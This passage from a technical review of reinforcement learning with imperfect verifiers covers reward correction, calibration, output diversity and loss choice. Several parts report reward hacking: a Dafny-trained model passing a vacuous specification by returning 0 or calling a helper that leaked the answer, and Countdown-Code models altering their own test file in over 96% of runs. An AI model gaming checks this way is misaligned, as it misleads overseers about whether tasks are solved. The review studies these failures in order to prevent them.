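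A proof checker is rarely wrong about whether a proof establishes a statement, but the statement may not express the intended problem. Any conclusion follows from a theorem's assumptions if they contradict each other, which makes the theorem vacuous. Translation can also change the meaning. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. If the translator overlooks this, the formal statement may be much easier than the original or even false. Gupta and Joshi report that one system that translated answers into Lean before proving them had a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six accepted answers was wrong.

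*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) shows how such errors can affect training. The thesis used Dafny, a language in which programs carry a formal specification and software proves that they meet it. Training raised the average reward on held-out tasks from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan read the outputs for five of those tasks. One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least zero, and the model passed by returning 0. Another specification included a helper function that computed the answer, so the model called it.

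Tan had a language model grade the specifications and kept 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks in a larger benchmark. Reward on the filtered tasks rose from 0.3% to 24.7%, then fell to 9.7%. The new tasks were also harder, so the drop does not show how much of the original gain was false. But the examples show why an average false-positive rate can mislead. On the cowbell task, the verifier would accept almost any program that returned a number, and the pass rate would be high because the task is trivial. Unlike the errors in the table, errors of this kind concentrate among problems that look easy.

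Rule-based answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of at least 99% on mathematics, but the matchers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. Acceptance also varied widely with configuration. Four configurations of common matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference.

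If a matcher rejects correct answers at random, the dataset gets smaller but its mix of correct solutions doesn't change. If it rejects every answer written as a fraction, solutions that end in fractions disappear from the training data. A problem whose answer has an unusual form may lose all its solutions, making it look as though the model can't solve it. Language models used as judges are more flexible about form, but they tend to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on competition problems in which a model-based verifier had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, while a rule-based one had rates of 0% and 10.4%.

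### When errors spoil training

Filtering raises the share of good outputs whenever (1 − m)/f is above 1, or equivalently when Youden's index, J = 1 − f − m, is positive. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same boundary for GRPO in a simplified model with random errors. Bad outputs die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. In their experiments on Python tasks, the switch between these outcomes occurred at J = 0. In their theory, when J is positive, noise slows learning but does not lower the final accuracy.

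Later evidence is less reassuring on that point. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with a KL penalty, noisy rewards lead to strictly lower final accuracy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that injecting errors while training two small models on GSM8K reduced accuracy, and that the loss persisted even with many more attempts per problem. By contrast, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that random error rates of up to 20% left an 8-billion-parameter model within one point of its clean baseline on MBPP, although their confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

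Random verifier errors do less harm than systematic ones, because a wrong output accepted once may be rejected the next time. A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so that program passes as often as a correct one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested systematic errors on simple arithmetic tasks and found that the overall error rate did not predict how much harm they did. In one case, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier.

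Persistent errors are not always so destructive. Zhang trained one group of models on MBPP's original tests and another on the extra tests. After 400 steps, the first group earned 8.37 points more reward in training, but its held-out pass rate was only 0.20 points lower, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the gap. The base model already wrote the same wrong programs, and their share of the rewards did not grow. A likely reason is that a flaw in one task's tests helps only on that task, while a magic word works on every problem. The experiments used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and provide little evidence about larger models or longer runs.

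Wrong answer keys seem to fall in between. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models on answer keys that contained the models' own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

### Abstention, uncertainty and partial progress

A pass-or-fail verifier gives the same score to a confident error, an honest "I don't know" and a proof that fails on its last line. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing has an expected reward of 0.1 and abstaining has a reward of 0, so guessing is better, and this holds however small the chance. Filtering also favors guessing, because every abstention fails the check and is removed from the training data.

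Filtering can also make a model sound more certain. Suppose that on Problem B the model sounds confident in 50% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. It then sounds confident in 23% of all samples but 50% of the accepted ones. If the trained model learns the tone more easily than the mathematics, it will sound confident about twice as often on new problems without being right much more often.

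Studies have found that models grow more confident when trained with reinforcement learning on binary correctness. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and found that its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model became excessively confident even in its wrong answers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that refusal rates often collapse after such training, and that more strongly trained models attempt far more factual questions. Whether the extra attempts are an improvement depends on how many of them are right.

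The problem is much smaller where the model is usually correct. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a model trained on binary rewards had an average overconfidence of 0.000 on a benchmark where it got 93% of answers right, and 0.389 on one where it got 5% right. Both were measured after training, so they don't show how much of the overconfidence the training caused.

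Binary verdicts also discard information about partial progress. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that strict checks give too little credit to partly correct and alternative answers, and they add a continuous score from a reward model. But partial credit can create new shortcuts. Tan's first reward gave some credit to programs that compiled but failed verification, and the model drifted towards templates that compiled.

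### Adjusting rewards for known error rates

If a developer knows f and m, they can correct the rewards on average. Let r be 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, and suppose the verifier's errors depend only on r. The expected verdict is f for a bad output and 1 − m for a good one, or in a single formula

E[V | r] = f + (1 − f − m)r

Subtracting f and dividing by the factor in front of r gives an unbiased estimate of the true reward:

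r̂ = (V − f) / (1 − f − m)

With f = 0.05 and m = 0, an accepted output gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets −0.053. On the problem the model solves 2% of the time, 1,000 draws produce about 69 accepted outputs and 931 rejected ones. The corrected rewards sum to 69 − 49 = 20, the true number of good outputs.

The correction works without identifying which 20 of the 69 are good, because the small penalties on rejected errors cancel, on average, the rewards for accepted errors of the same kind. Plain rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards the rejected outputs, so it has no penalties to cancel those rewards. The correction doesn't help if the verifier accepts a particular wrong program every time, because no rejected copies of that program exist. As J approaches zero, the corrected rewards become very large and noisy.

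With group-based algorithms such as GRPO, developers have to apply the correction after normalizing the rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which would exactly undo a correction made earlier. El Mansouri and colleagues applied the correction after this step, using error rates estimated from labelled examples, and improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code.

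Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived this correction and a second one. Gupta and Joshi explain that the second needs only the false-negative rate, which a developer can estimate by having a small model recheck about 10% of rejected answers. With real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. On answer keys that contained the model's own errors, it failed even when given the true error rates, as one would expect if the errors depend on the question.

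Accepting fewer outputs is another option. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) compared noise correction with a stricter selection rule under five patterns of error. When false positives dominated, the stricter rule selected 40% of candidates instead of 86%. The error rate among selected candidates was 7.4% instead of 10.3%, and final accuracy was 2 points higher.

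### Better checks

Stronger tests remove persistent errors that no adjustment of the rewards can fix, but they require knowing the right outputs. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, used human solutions to determine these. For each programming problem, a language model wrote ten programs that generate test inputs. The researchers drew 15 candidate tests from each program and kept those on which the human solutions agreed. They added 430,215 correctness tests, then removed unreliable tests, solutions and problems, which left 2,723 of the original 12,275 problems.

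Language models can write tests without human solutions, but the reliability of these tests is limited. In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used model-written tests to pick the best of five programs. With ten tests per problem, DeepSeek-R1's tests identified the best program 83.8% of the time on one benchmark, and more tests raised this to 91.6%. On a second benchmark, extra tests stopped helping. Stricter tests also have the drawback that Gureja and colleagues measured, since faulty ones disproportionately remove hard problems.

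A verifier has to examine the steps to catch right answers with wrong reasoning. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem, then trained a small model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against it. The reasoning was faulty in 98.2% of right answers that scored 0 and in 17.6% of those that scored 10. Using this score as the reward instead of answer matching reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50. On a 2024 competition, the share of problems with at least one soundly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini also judged the final solutions, though a check against human annotators found no bias towards the new model.

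Several imperfect verifiers can sometimes replace one good one. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) estimate each verifier's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, using labels for about 1% of the data. They use these estimates to choose among answers rather than to train on them. The method assumes that verifiers err independently once the true answer is fixed. Language-model judges often don't. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

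### Rewarding honest uncertainty

The simplest way to credit abstention is to penalise errors. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. More generally, if the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t), an answer with chance c of being right has an expected reward of c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t), which exceeds the 0 for abstaining exactly when c > t. The *TruthRL* penalty corresponds to t = 0.5, so a model should abstain on Problem B, where its chance of being right is 0.1.

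Abstaining on hard problems has a cost during training, because a model that stops attempting Problem B produces no successes to learn from. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) raises this objection and instead has the model answer every question and state a probability q of being right. The reward is

V − (q − V)²

If the chance of passing is c, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = c, which gives c². On Problem B, where c = 0.1, stating 0.1 earns 0.01 on average, while claiming certainty earns −0.8. Since c² rises with c, the model still gains by becoming more accurate.

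Both terms are necessary. With the squared penalty alone, a model can get the maximum score of 0 by giving a wrong answer with confidence 0, and in the paper's experiments a model trained this way collapsed to empty or trivial answers. A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest probabilities, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it can make deliberate errors score higher than honest attempts. On Problem B, the best honest attempt would score −0.23 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 would score 0.

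Researchers disagree about whether better calibration lowers accuracy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that its method was more accurate and better calibrated than the other calibration methods it tested. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing calibration methods lowered accuracy. Either way, the stated probability is the chance of passing the verifier. A perfectly calibrated model would state a probability of 10% on Problem B, although it reasons soundly only 4% of the time.

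A developer who filters samples could apply the same idea by keeping some abstentions on problems with low pass rates. *CalibraRL* (2026) similarly bases the reward for abstaining in reinforcement learning on how often the model's other attempts at the question are right, which discourages the model from abstaining on questions it can answer.

### Auditing by pass rate

An audit of accepted samples can reveal most of these errors if its results aren't averaged over the whole dataset. The developer sorts problems into bands by pass rate, draws perhaps 100 accepted samples from each band, and checks them more strictly than the verifier does. The stricter check can be a larger test suite for code, and a person or a language model for mathematics. The model can be prompted, as in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), to find the earliest flawed step even when the final answer is right.

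If the verifier's errors are spread evenly over bad outputs, the share of bad samples should rise as the pass rate falls, roughly as in the table above. A high share among problems that nearly always pass suggests vacuous statements or leaked answers. Errors may also cluster in particular problems within a band. On the 77 of 250 MBPP training tasks that Zhang flagged in advance, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Flagging them took only 16 base-model samples per task. Gupta and Joshi note that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the expected false positives.

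Sixteen samples are too few to rule out frequent mistaken passes on a hard problem. If four of them pass and all four are good, the true share of bad samples among those that pass could still be as high as 60%, so the developer has to pool hard problems or draw more samples. The developer also has to repeat the audit as the model changes. When Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, trained a model with its own majority vote as the verifier, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 95% to 80%.

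Estimating false negatives also requires a sample of rejected outputs from each band. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of rejected answers were correct. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects, also depends on the pass rate. With that 38.5% share, and assuming no accepted answers are wrong, the verifier would reject 9% of correct answers at a pass rate of 0.8 and 78% at a pass rate of 0.1.

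## Choosing a loss that keeps the variety of correct outputs

The success-conditioned distribution p+ keeps all correct outputs in their original proportions, so a model that matched it would lose only its errors. Trained models usually lose some correct outputs as well. In an experiment by Kruszewski and colleagues, reinforcement learning with GRPO raised a Lean prover's success rate on a single attempt from 55.3% to 70.0%. But the base model caught up at about 16 attempts per problem, and with 256 attempts it solved 86.5% of the problems, compared with 81.0% for the trained model.

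Since p+ preserves variety, the narrowing must come from training. It comes partly from how the loss weights different errors and partly from the path the model takes towards the optimum.

### The two directions of KL divergence

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is maximum likelihood on samples from p+, so it minimises the forward KL, KL(p+‖p_θ). The model has to give every accepted output some probability, because a probability near zero on any of them makes this divergence very large. Probability on wrong outputs raises the loss only by leaving less for the correct ones.

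The reverse KL, KL(p_θ‖p+), weights each output by the model's own probability, so a correct output that the model has dropped adds nothing. But any probability on a rejected output makes it infinite, and a language model always leaves some there. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β instead minimises KL(p_θ‖p_β), where p_β is the optimum for that penalty. This divergence is finite because p_β gives wrong outputs a little probability. With β = 0.01 on Problem A, each percentage point of probability on wrong answers adds about 1 nat to the divergence, while dropping the unusual solution altogether adds only 0.29 nats.

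If a model can match its target exactly, both directions give the same result. A model that is too simple can only approximate the target, and the direction determines which approximation it learns. Suppose every solution to Problem A has two steps and is correct only if both steps use the same method, standard or unusual. In a very simple model, the second step can't depend on the first, so the model uses the standard method with probability s at each step. It writes the standard solution with probability s², the unusual one with probability (1 − s)², and a wrong mixture with probability 2s(1 − s).

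Minimising the forward KL from p+ gives s = 0.75, so the model writes the standard solution 56% of the time, the unusual one 6% and a wrong mixture of the two 38%. It fails almost twice as often as the base model. Maximising the pass rate drives s to 1 if it starts above 0.5 and to 0 if it starts below. The model then never fails, but it has lost one of the two methods. On a new problem that only the unusual method can solve, the forward-KL model would succeed 6% of the time with one attempt and 98% of the time with 64, while a model that always used the standard method would never succeed.

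### Why capable models also narrow

A model can lose correct outputs even when nothing stops it from fitting p+. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied a policy that chooses among several equally good actions and one bad one. They proved that without a KL penalty, both REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, and a simplified GRPO eventually make the policy choose a single good action every time. When the policy happens to sample one good action, training makes that action more likely, so the policy samples it more often and training reinforces it again.

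Unequal starting probabilities produce the same effect without any sampling noise. Suppose each output on Problem A has its own score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The gradient of the pass rate with respect to a correct output's score is then p_θ(y|x) times the probability of a wrong answer. At the start, this is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the standard solution and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the unusual one, so the odds immediately begin to shift toward the standard solution. If training follows the exact gradient until the pass rate reaches 99%, the standard solution ends at 90% and the unusual one at 9%. The odds rise from 3 to 1 to about 10 to 1, even though this model could have represented p+ perfectly.

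Dang and colleagues proved that REINFORCE with a KL penalty ends with the good actions in their initial proportions. The penalty therefore preserves existing variety but can't add to it.

Small samples also favour common solutions. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analysed training that rewards only the correct outputs found in a sample from the base model. They proved that, of two correct outputs, the one with the higher base probability is at least as likely to gain from training. They call this selection bias. On Problem A, four samples have a 3% chance of missing the standard solution and a 41% chance of missing the unusual one. When only the standard solution appears, training treats the unusual one like an error. With β = 0.5, its probability then falls from 0.20 to 0.04 at the optimum. Repeated rounds of sampling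 can compound such losses.

Gai and colleagues also describe a "reinforcement bias" in which, if every correct output is rewarded, each gains probability in proportion to its base probability. Proportional gains don't change the relative odds of the correct outputs, so this effect alone doesn't reduce their variety.

### Losses between the two directions

Kruszewski and colleagues trained models with α-divergences, a family of losses that runs from one direction of KL to the other:

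D_α = ( 1 − Σ_y p_θ(y|x)^α p+(y|x)^(1−α) ) / ( α(1 − α) )

As α goes to 0 this becomes the forward KL, and as α goes to 1 it becomes the reverse KL. For the two-step model of Problem A, minimising D_α gives:

| α | Standard solution | Unusual solution | Wrong mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0 | 0 |

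The switch at 0.5 is peculiar to this example, but the trade-off is general. Let P be the trained model's pass rate and p̃ its distribution over accepted outputs, renormalised. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that

D_α(p_θ, p+) = (1 − P^α) / (α(1 − α)) + P^α D_α(p̃, p+)

The first term depends only on the model's pass rate P, and the second compares the model's mix of accepted outputs, p̃, with the mix in p+. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit for any P below 1, so training concentrates on the pass rate. As α approaches 0, the sum becomes −log P + KL(p+‖p̃), and neither term automatically dominates.

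Their algorithm, α-DPG, samples from the current model and applies a policy gradient in which the verdict is replaced by a "pseudo-reward":

R = min( (p+(y|x) / p_θ(y|x))^(1−α) − 1, M )

Every wrong output gets a reward of −1. A correct output's reward rises as its probability falls further below its target. Suppose the model has narrowed on Problem A, so that it gives the standard solution 95% of the time and the unusual one 5%. With α = 0, the standard solution gets −0.21 and the unusual one gets +4, which pushes the model back towards p+. With α = 0.999, both rewards are within 0.002 of zero, so they do almost nothing to restore the unusual solution. Close to α = 1, the algorithm behaves like REINFORCE with the verifier's verdict as the reward.

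Kruszewski and colleagues cap the pseudo-reward at M = 10 because very large ratios would make training unstable. To compute p+, they also need the pass rate Z, which they estimate from four samples of the current model, with a minimum of 0.0001. They weight each accepted sample by p0/p_θ because it did not come from the base model. Using 128 base-model samples per problem instead brought no clear advantage. Four samples still give a crude signal. If only one passes, its estimated ratio p+/p_θ is 4 (unless the minimum applies), whether the solution is common or rare, so the method can favour a neglected solution over a common one only when several samples pass.

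At α = 0, α-DPG has the same loss as rejection-sampling fine-tuning. But α-DPG keeps drawing new samples from the improving model, so more of them pass the verifier and the model can't overfit a fixed dataset.

### The Lean experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs. They took 10,000 solvable problems and held out 200 for testing. Each of the 200 training steps used 128 problems, with four proofs per problem. After training, they sampled 256 proofs per test problem from each model.

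| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

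As the theory predicts, low values of α kept or slightly extended the range of problems the model could solve, and high values performed best on a single attempt. GRPO made many medium and hard problems easy but left others with no correct proof in 256 attempts. With α = 0.25, only three problems became unsolvable in this sense.

The overall trend across values of α is more reliable than any single setting, because one test problem changes the score by half a point. The setting α = 0.96 looks like the best compromise, with almost the same pass@1 as GRPO and a pass@256 five points higher, but pass@256 fell to 81.5% at α = 0.97 before rising to 83.5% at 0.98. At 256 attempts, α = 0.25 solved only four more problems than the base model. A strong KL penalty also came close to α = 0.25 on both pass@1 and pass@256, and it is simpler to add to an existing GRPO run.

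Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on one task and one base model. Without the cap on the pseudo-reward, the method was unstable for α of about 0.5 or less. They don't know whether low α helps because it has a better optimum or because the model takes a better path during training. They suggest testing this by raising α gradually. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained at high α throughout, the path matters.

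### Measuring variety among correct outputs

A fall in variety can be harmless, because wrong answers also vary and a model may just be producing fewer of them. In the Lean experiment, GRPO reduced the entropy of the library theorems used in proofs from 4.14 to 2.60, compared with 3.87 for α = 0.25. These figures cover all the proofs a model wrote, including failed ones, so some of the reduction may reflect fewer failures.

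Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated the two effects. They compared versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model, at successive stages of training. They drew 16 outputs per prompt, measured the average distance between text embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), and repeated the measurement on the correct outputs alone. The share of the fall in variety that remained among correct outputs was:

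| Task | Share that is narrowing among correct outputs |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following formatting instructions) | 83.4% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 38% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, then, most of the lost variety had been among incorrect programs, but this finding depends on how variety is measured. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of the code instead, they found that one trained model's correct programs were much alike. They removed the reasoning before measuring, so their results don't show whether a model reaches the same answer by different routes.

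Drawing several samples helps less when a model's correct outputs become less varied. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, one of which had twice as much variety among its correct answers. Choosing the most common of 16 answers raised the more varied model's accuracy by 15% and the other's by 7%.

A developer can measure narrowing relative to p+ without embeddings. As before, let r be the average rise in the log-probability of held-out accepted samples. If the pass rate has gone from Z to P, then

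KL(p+‖p̃) = log(P/Z) − r

The narrowing is zero if the model has kept all accepted outputs in their original proportions. For the model that always passes on Problem A but writes the standard solution 95% of the time, log(P/Z) is 0.223 and r is −0.002, so the narrowing is 0.225 nats. The pass rate has risen by a quarter, but the accepted samples have not become more likely on average. The formula applies to each problem separately, so the developer should average the result over problems. It needs a reasonable estimate of both pass rates, which is hard to get where successes are rare.

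Comparing pass@k with pass@1 is cruder but easier. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time, and training raises one pass rate to 1 and lowers the other to 0.02. Average pass@1 rises from 0.50 to 0.51, but average pass@16 falls from nearly 1 to 0.64. The number of attempts at which narrowing becomes visible varies widely. In one comparison by Gai and colleagues, GRPO was still slightly ahead of its base model at 2,048 attempts and fell behind only at 3,072.

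### Supervised training narrows too

The forward KL protects only the variety in the training data, so supervised training does not guarantee varied outputs if the examples are all alike. Karouzos and colleagues found that supervised training on reasoning traces from two teacher models removed 62% of Olmo's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model removed only 7%, but the resulting model was also much less accurate. It solved 50–61% of grade-school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the fully trained reasoning model.

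Too many passes over the same examples can also make a model's outputs less varied. Dang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased mathematics examples. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k for larger k peaked much earlier and then fell. When they averaged the model's weights after the first epoch with its weights from a later checkpoint, in equal parts, both measures kept rising as training went on. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning than either an early or a late checkpoint.

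Raising the sampling temperature increased pass@k, but not to the level of the averaged model, and it reduced pass@1. Developers who train on filtered data for several epochs should therefore save early checkpoints and track pass@k as well as accuracy.

### Rewarding unlikely correct outputs

Another remedy is to give correct outputs a higher reward when the model rarely writes them. Gai and colleagues do this by subtracting γ log p(y|x) from the reward of a correct output. If p is the base model's probability p0, the optimum under a KL penalty with weight β gives correct outputs probabilities proportional to p0^(1−γ/β). On Problem A, the odds of the standard solution over the unusual one fall from 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1 when γ is half of β, and to even when the two are equal. Unlike α-DPG, this method has a target more even than p+. In practice, Gai and colleagues compute p with the recent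 model that generated the sample.

For wrong outputs, they reverse the sign, which penalises unlikely errors more than common ones. On mathematics benchmarks, the combination improved pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points over GRPO and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. At 8,192 attempts, GRPO scored 3.8 points below the base model, while the combination scored 1.6 points above it.

Encouraging variety in all outputs, right or wrong, is riskier. Gai and colleagues added a general entropy bonus on four tasks and found that its effect on pass@8 depended on how many distinct solutions the problems had. The bonus lowered the score by 9% on logic puzzles, which averaged 1.5 solutions, and raised it by 3.4% on arithmetic puzzles, which averaged 15.7. Restricting the bonus to correct outputs avoids much of the drop in score, but the verifier has to be reliable, because a rare wrong answer that passes the check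 would also earn the bonus.

### Sampling different approaches

Developers can also add variety before filtering, without changing the loss. Gurung and colleagues ask the model to propose several approaches to a problem, either as a list or as the branches of a decision tree. They then generate a solution from each approach, keep the solutions that pass, and train the model on them with only the original problem as the prompt. The accepted solutions no longer follow p+, because the added instructions change what the model writes.

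Qwen3-4B was trained on programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 ordinary attempts, then tested on equally hard problems from two other benchmarks. The sampling budget is the number of solutions sampled per training problem.

| Training data | Budget | Held-out pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 5.2 |
| Ordinary samples, correct | 4 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary samples, correct | 64 | 6.5 |
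| Tree of approaches, correct | 4 | 15.5 |
| List of approaches, correct | 4 | 17.5 |
| Tree of approaches, incorrect | 4 | 12.8 |
| List of approaches, incorrect | 4 | 14.8 |

Training only on failures from the varied sampling worked better than training on successes from ordinary sampling, even when ordinary sampling had 16 times the budget. The varied sampling also found more correct solutions, but that doesn't fully explain the gain. In ordinary self-training, a model trained on unfiltered samples only learns to behave as it already does. Here the proposed approaches shift the distribution, so the model can learn something new even from failed attempts. Correctness still helped, by about 2.7 points in both cases.

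The budgets don't count the one extra model call per problem used to propose the approaches. The advantage also lasted through later reinforcement learning in this model, which ended at 18.0% after training on the tree data and 10.9% after training on ordinary samples. For a second model, reinforcement learning reached similar scores from every starting point, but it got there faster after training on the varied data.

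### Learning the mix from demonstrations

None of these methods can tell a sound solution from a lucky guess if the verifier accepts both. Human examples can supply some of the missing information. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) train a discriminator, a second model that learns to distinguish the generative model's accepted outputs from human ones. The reward is V(x,y) × D, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the output, so outputs the verifier rejects still get zero reward.

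If the discriminator is optimal, the expected reward is the pass rate multiplied by

Σ_z p_θ(z|x) ρ(z|x) / ( p_θ(z|x) + ρ(z|x) )

where z is the part of the output the discriminator sees and ρ is its distribution in the demonstrations. This sum is largest when the two distributions are equal. On Problem A, the model would therefore be drawn towards the proportions in which people use the two methods, whatever the base model's proportions were. As the model overuses a solution, the discriminator learns to recognise it and the reward falls.

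In a bug-fixing task, ordinary reinforcement learning produced fixes that passed the tests but rewrote most of the code. The new method raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping its edits about as small as human ones. In story writing, where another language model judged quality, more than half of the stories from ordinary reinforcement learning had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of human stories. The new method stayed much closer to the human mix, but its win rate was slightly lower.

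Damani and colleagues also tested their method on an existing task, Countdown-Code, in which the model could pass by altering its own test file. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and a KL penalty cheated more than 96% of the time at every penalty strength they tried, while models trained with their method cheated about 1% of the time. The demonstrations came from another model, which cheated in a tenth of them. The discriminator could see the altered file but not the model's reasoning, so the same set-up would not catch a lucky guess that looked like an ordinary answer.

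The method needs a fair number of demonstrations, and training two models against each other can be unstable. Results also depend on the discriminator's input. When Damani and colleagues gave it complete stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the model's stories swung between long and short. Giving it summaries of plot, style and tone instead worked better.

### Filtering again at run time

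A model trained with the forward KL covers more correct outputs but makes more mistakes. If the verifier is available when people use the model, a developer can remove those mistakes by sampling until an output passes. Kim and colleagues show that this removes the −log P part of the forward KL and leaves KL(p+‖p̃), the difference in the mix of accepted outputs. For the two-step model of Problem A trained with the forward KL, the total is 0.56 nats, and filtering removes the 0.47 that comes from wrong outputs. The filtered model always passes and writes the unusual solution 10% of the time, but it takes an average of 1.6 samples to produce each output. Filtering doesn't help a model that always writes the standard solution, because it can't restore outputs the model no longer produces.

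Sampling from the base model until something passes gives exactly p+, but it can be very slow. In the experiment with texts containing "amazing", it took about 435 samples per accepted text. Kim and colleagues first used a prompt that asked for the word, then trained the model with the α = 0 method, and reduced this to 2.4 samples. In a second task, which required a happy ending to a story that began badly, the acceptance rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

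Supervised training on filtered base-model samples did worse with the same sampling budget because few samples passed. Prompting alone raised the acceptance rate, but the accepted texts were less varied. Their average similarity was 0.488, compared with 0.365 for texts from p+ and 0.372 for the trained and filtered model. The prompted model also tended to put "amazing" near the beginning of the text.

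Run-time filtering guarantees only that the output passes the verifier, so false positives still get through. It also needs a limit on the number of attempts, since a problem with a pass rate of 0.005 takes 200 samples on average and sampling would never stop on an impossible one. A proof checker works as well on a new theorem as on a training problem, and users can sometimes supply tests for the code they want. Answer matching doesn't work at run time, because a new mathematics question has no answer key.

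## How much weight hard problems get in the gradient

The loss also affects how much each problem contributes to training. A developer building a dataset can set quotas to give hard problems more examples. Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset, so each problem's influence depends on how the algorithm scales rewards, which developers often treat as a detail of noise reduction.

From here on, Z is the pass rate on problem x of the model in training. It starts at the base model's pass rate and changes with every update. Its gradient, ∇Z, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the pass rate fastest. Many algorithms follow, on average, a gradient of the form

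E_x[ w(Z) ∇Z ]

where the average is over problems. They differ only in the weight w. If w is the derivative of some function h, the algorithm maximises the average of h(Z).

Davis and Recht (2025) derived h for three algorithms in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* REINFORCE adds up the steps towards every accepted sample and divides the total by the number of samples drawn. Rejection sampling from the current model continues until it has a set number of successes, then takes the average step towards them. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

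| Algorithm | Maximises | w(Z) | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √Z | 1/√(Z(1−Z)) | 2.5 | 3.33 |
| Rejection sampling until success | log Z | 1/Z | 1.25 | 10 |

GRPO's weight comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(Z(1−Z)) for a verdict that equals 1 with probability Z. Subtracting the average reward does not change the direction of the expected gradient. The table entry is the limit for large groups, where Problem B gets 1.33 times the weight of Problem A. Davis and Recht also give a formula for finite groups. With eight samples per problem, the weights are 2.1 for Problem A and 2.3 for Problem B, so most of the extra weight on Problem B disappears.

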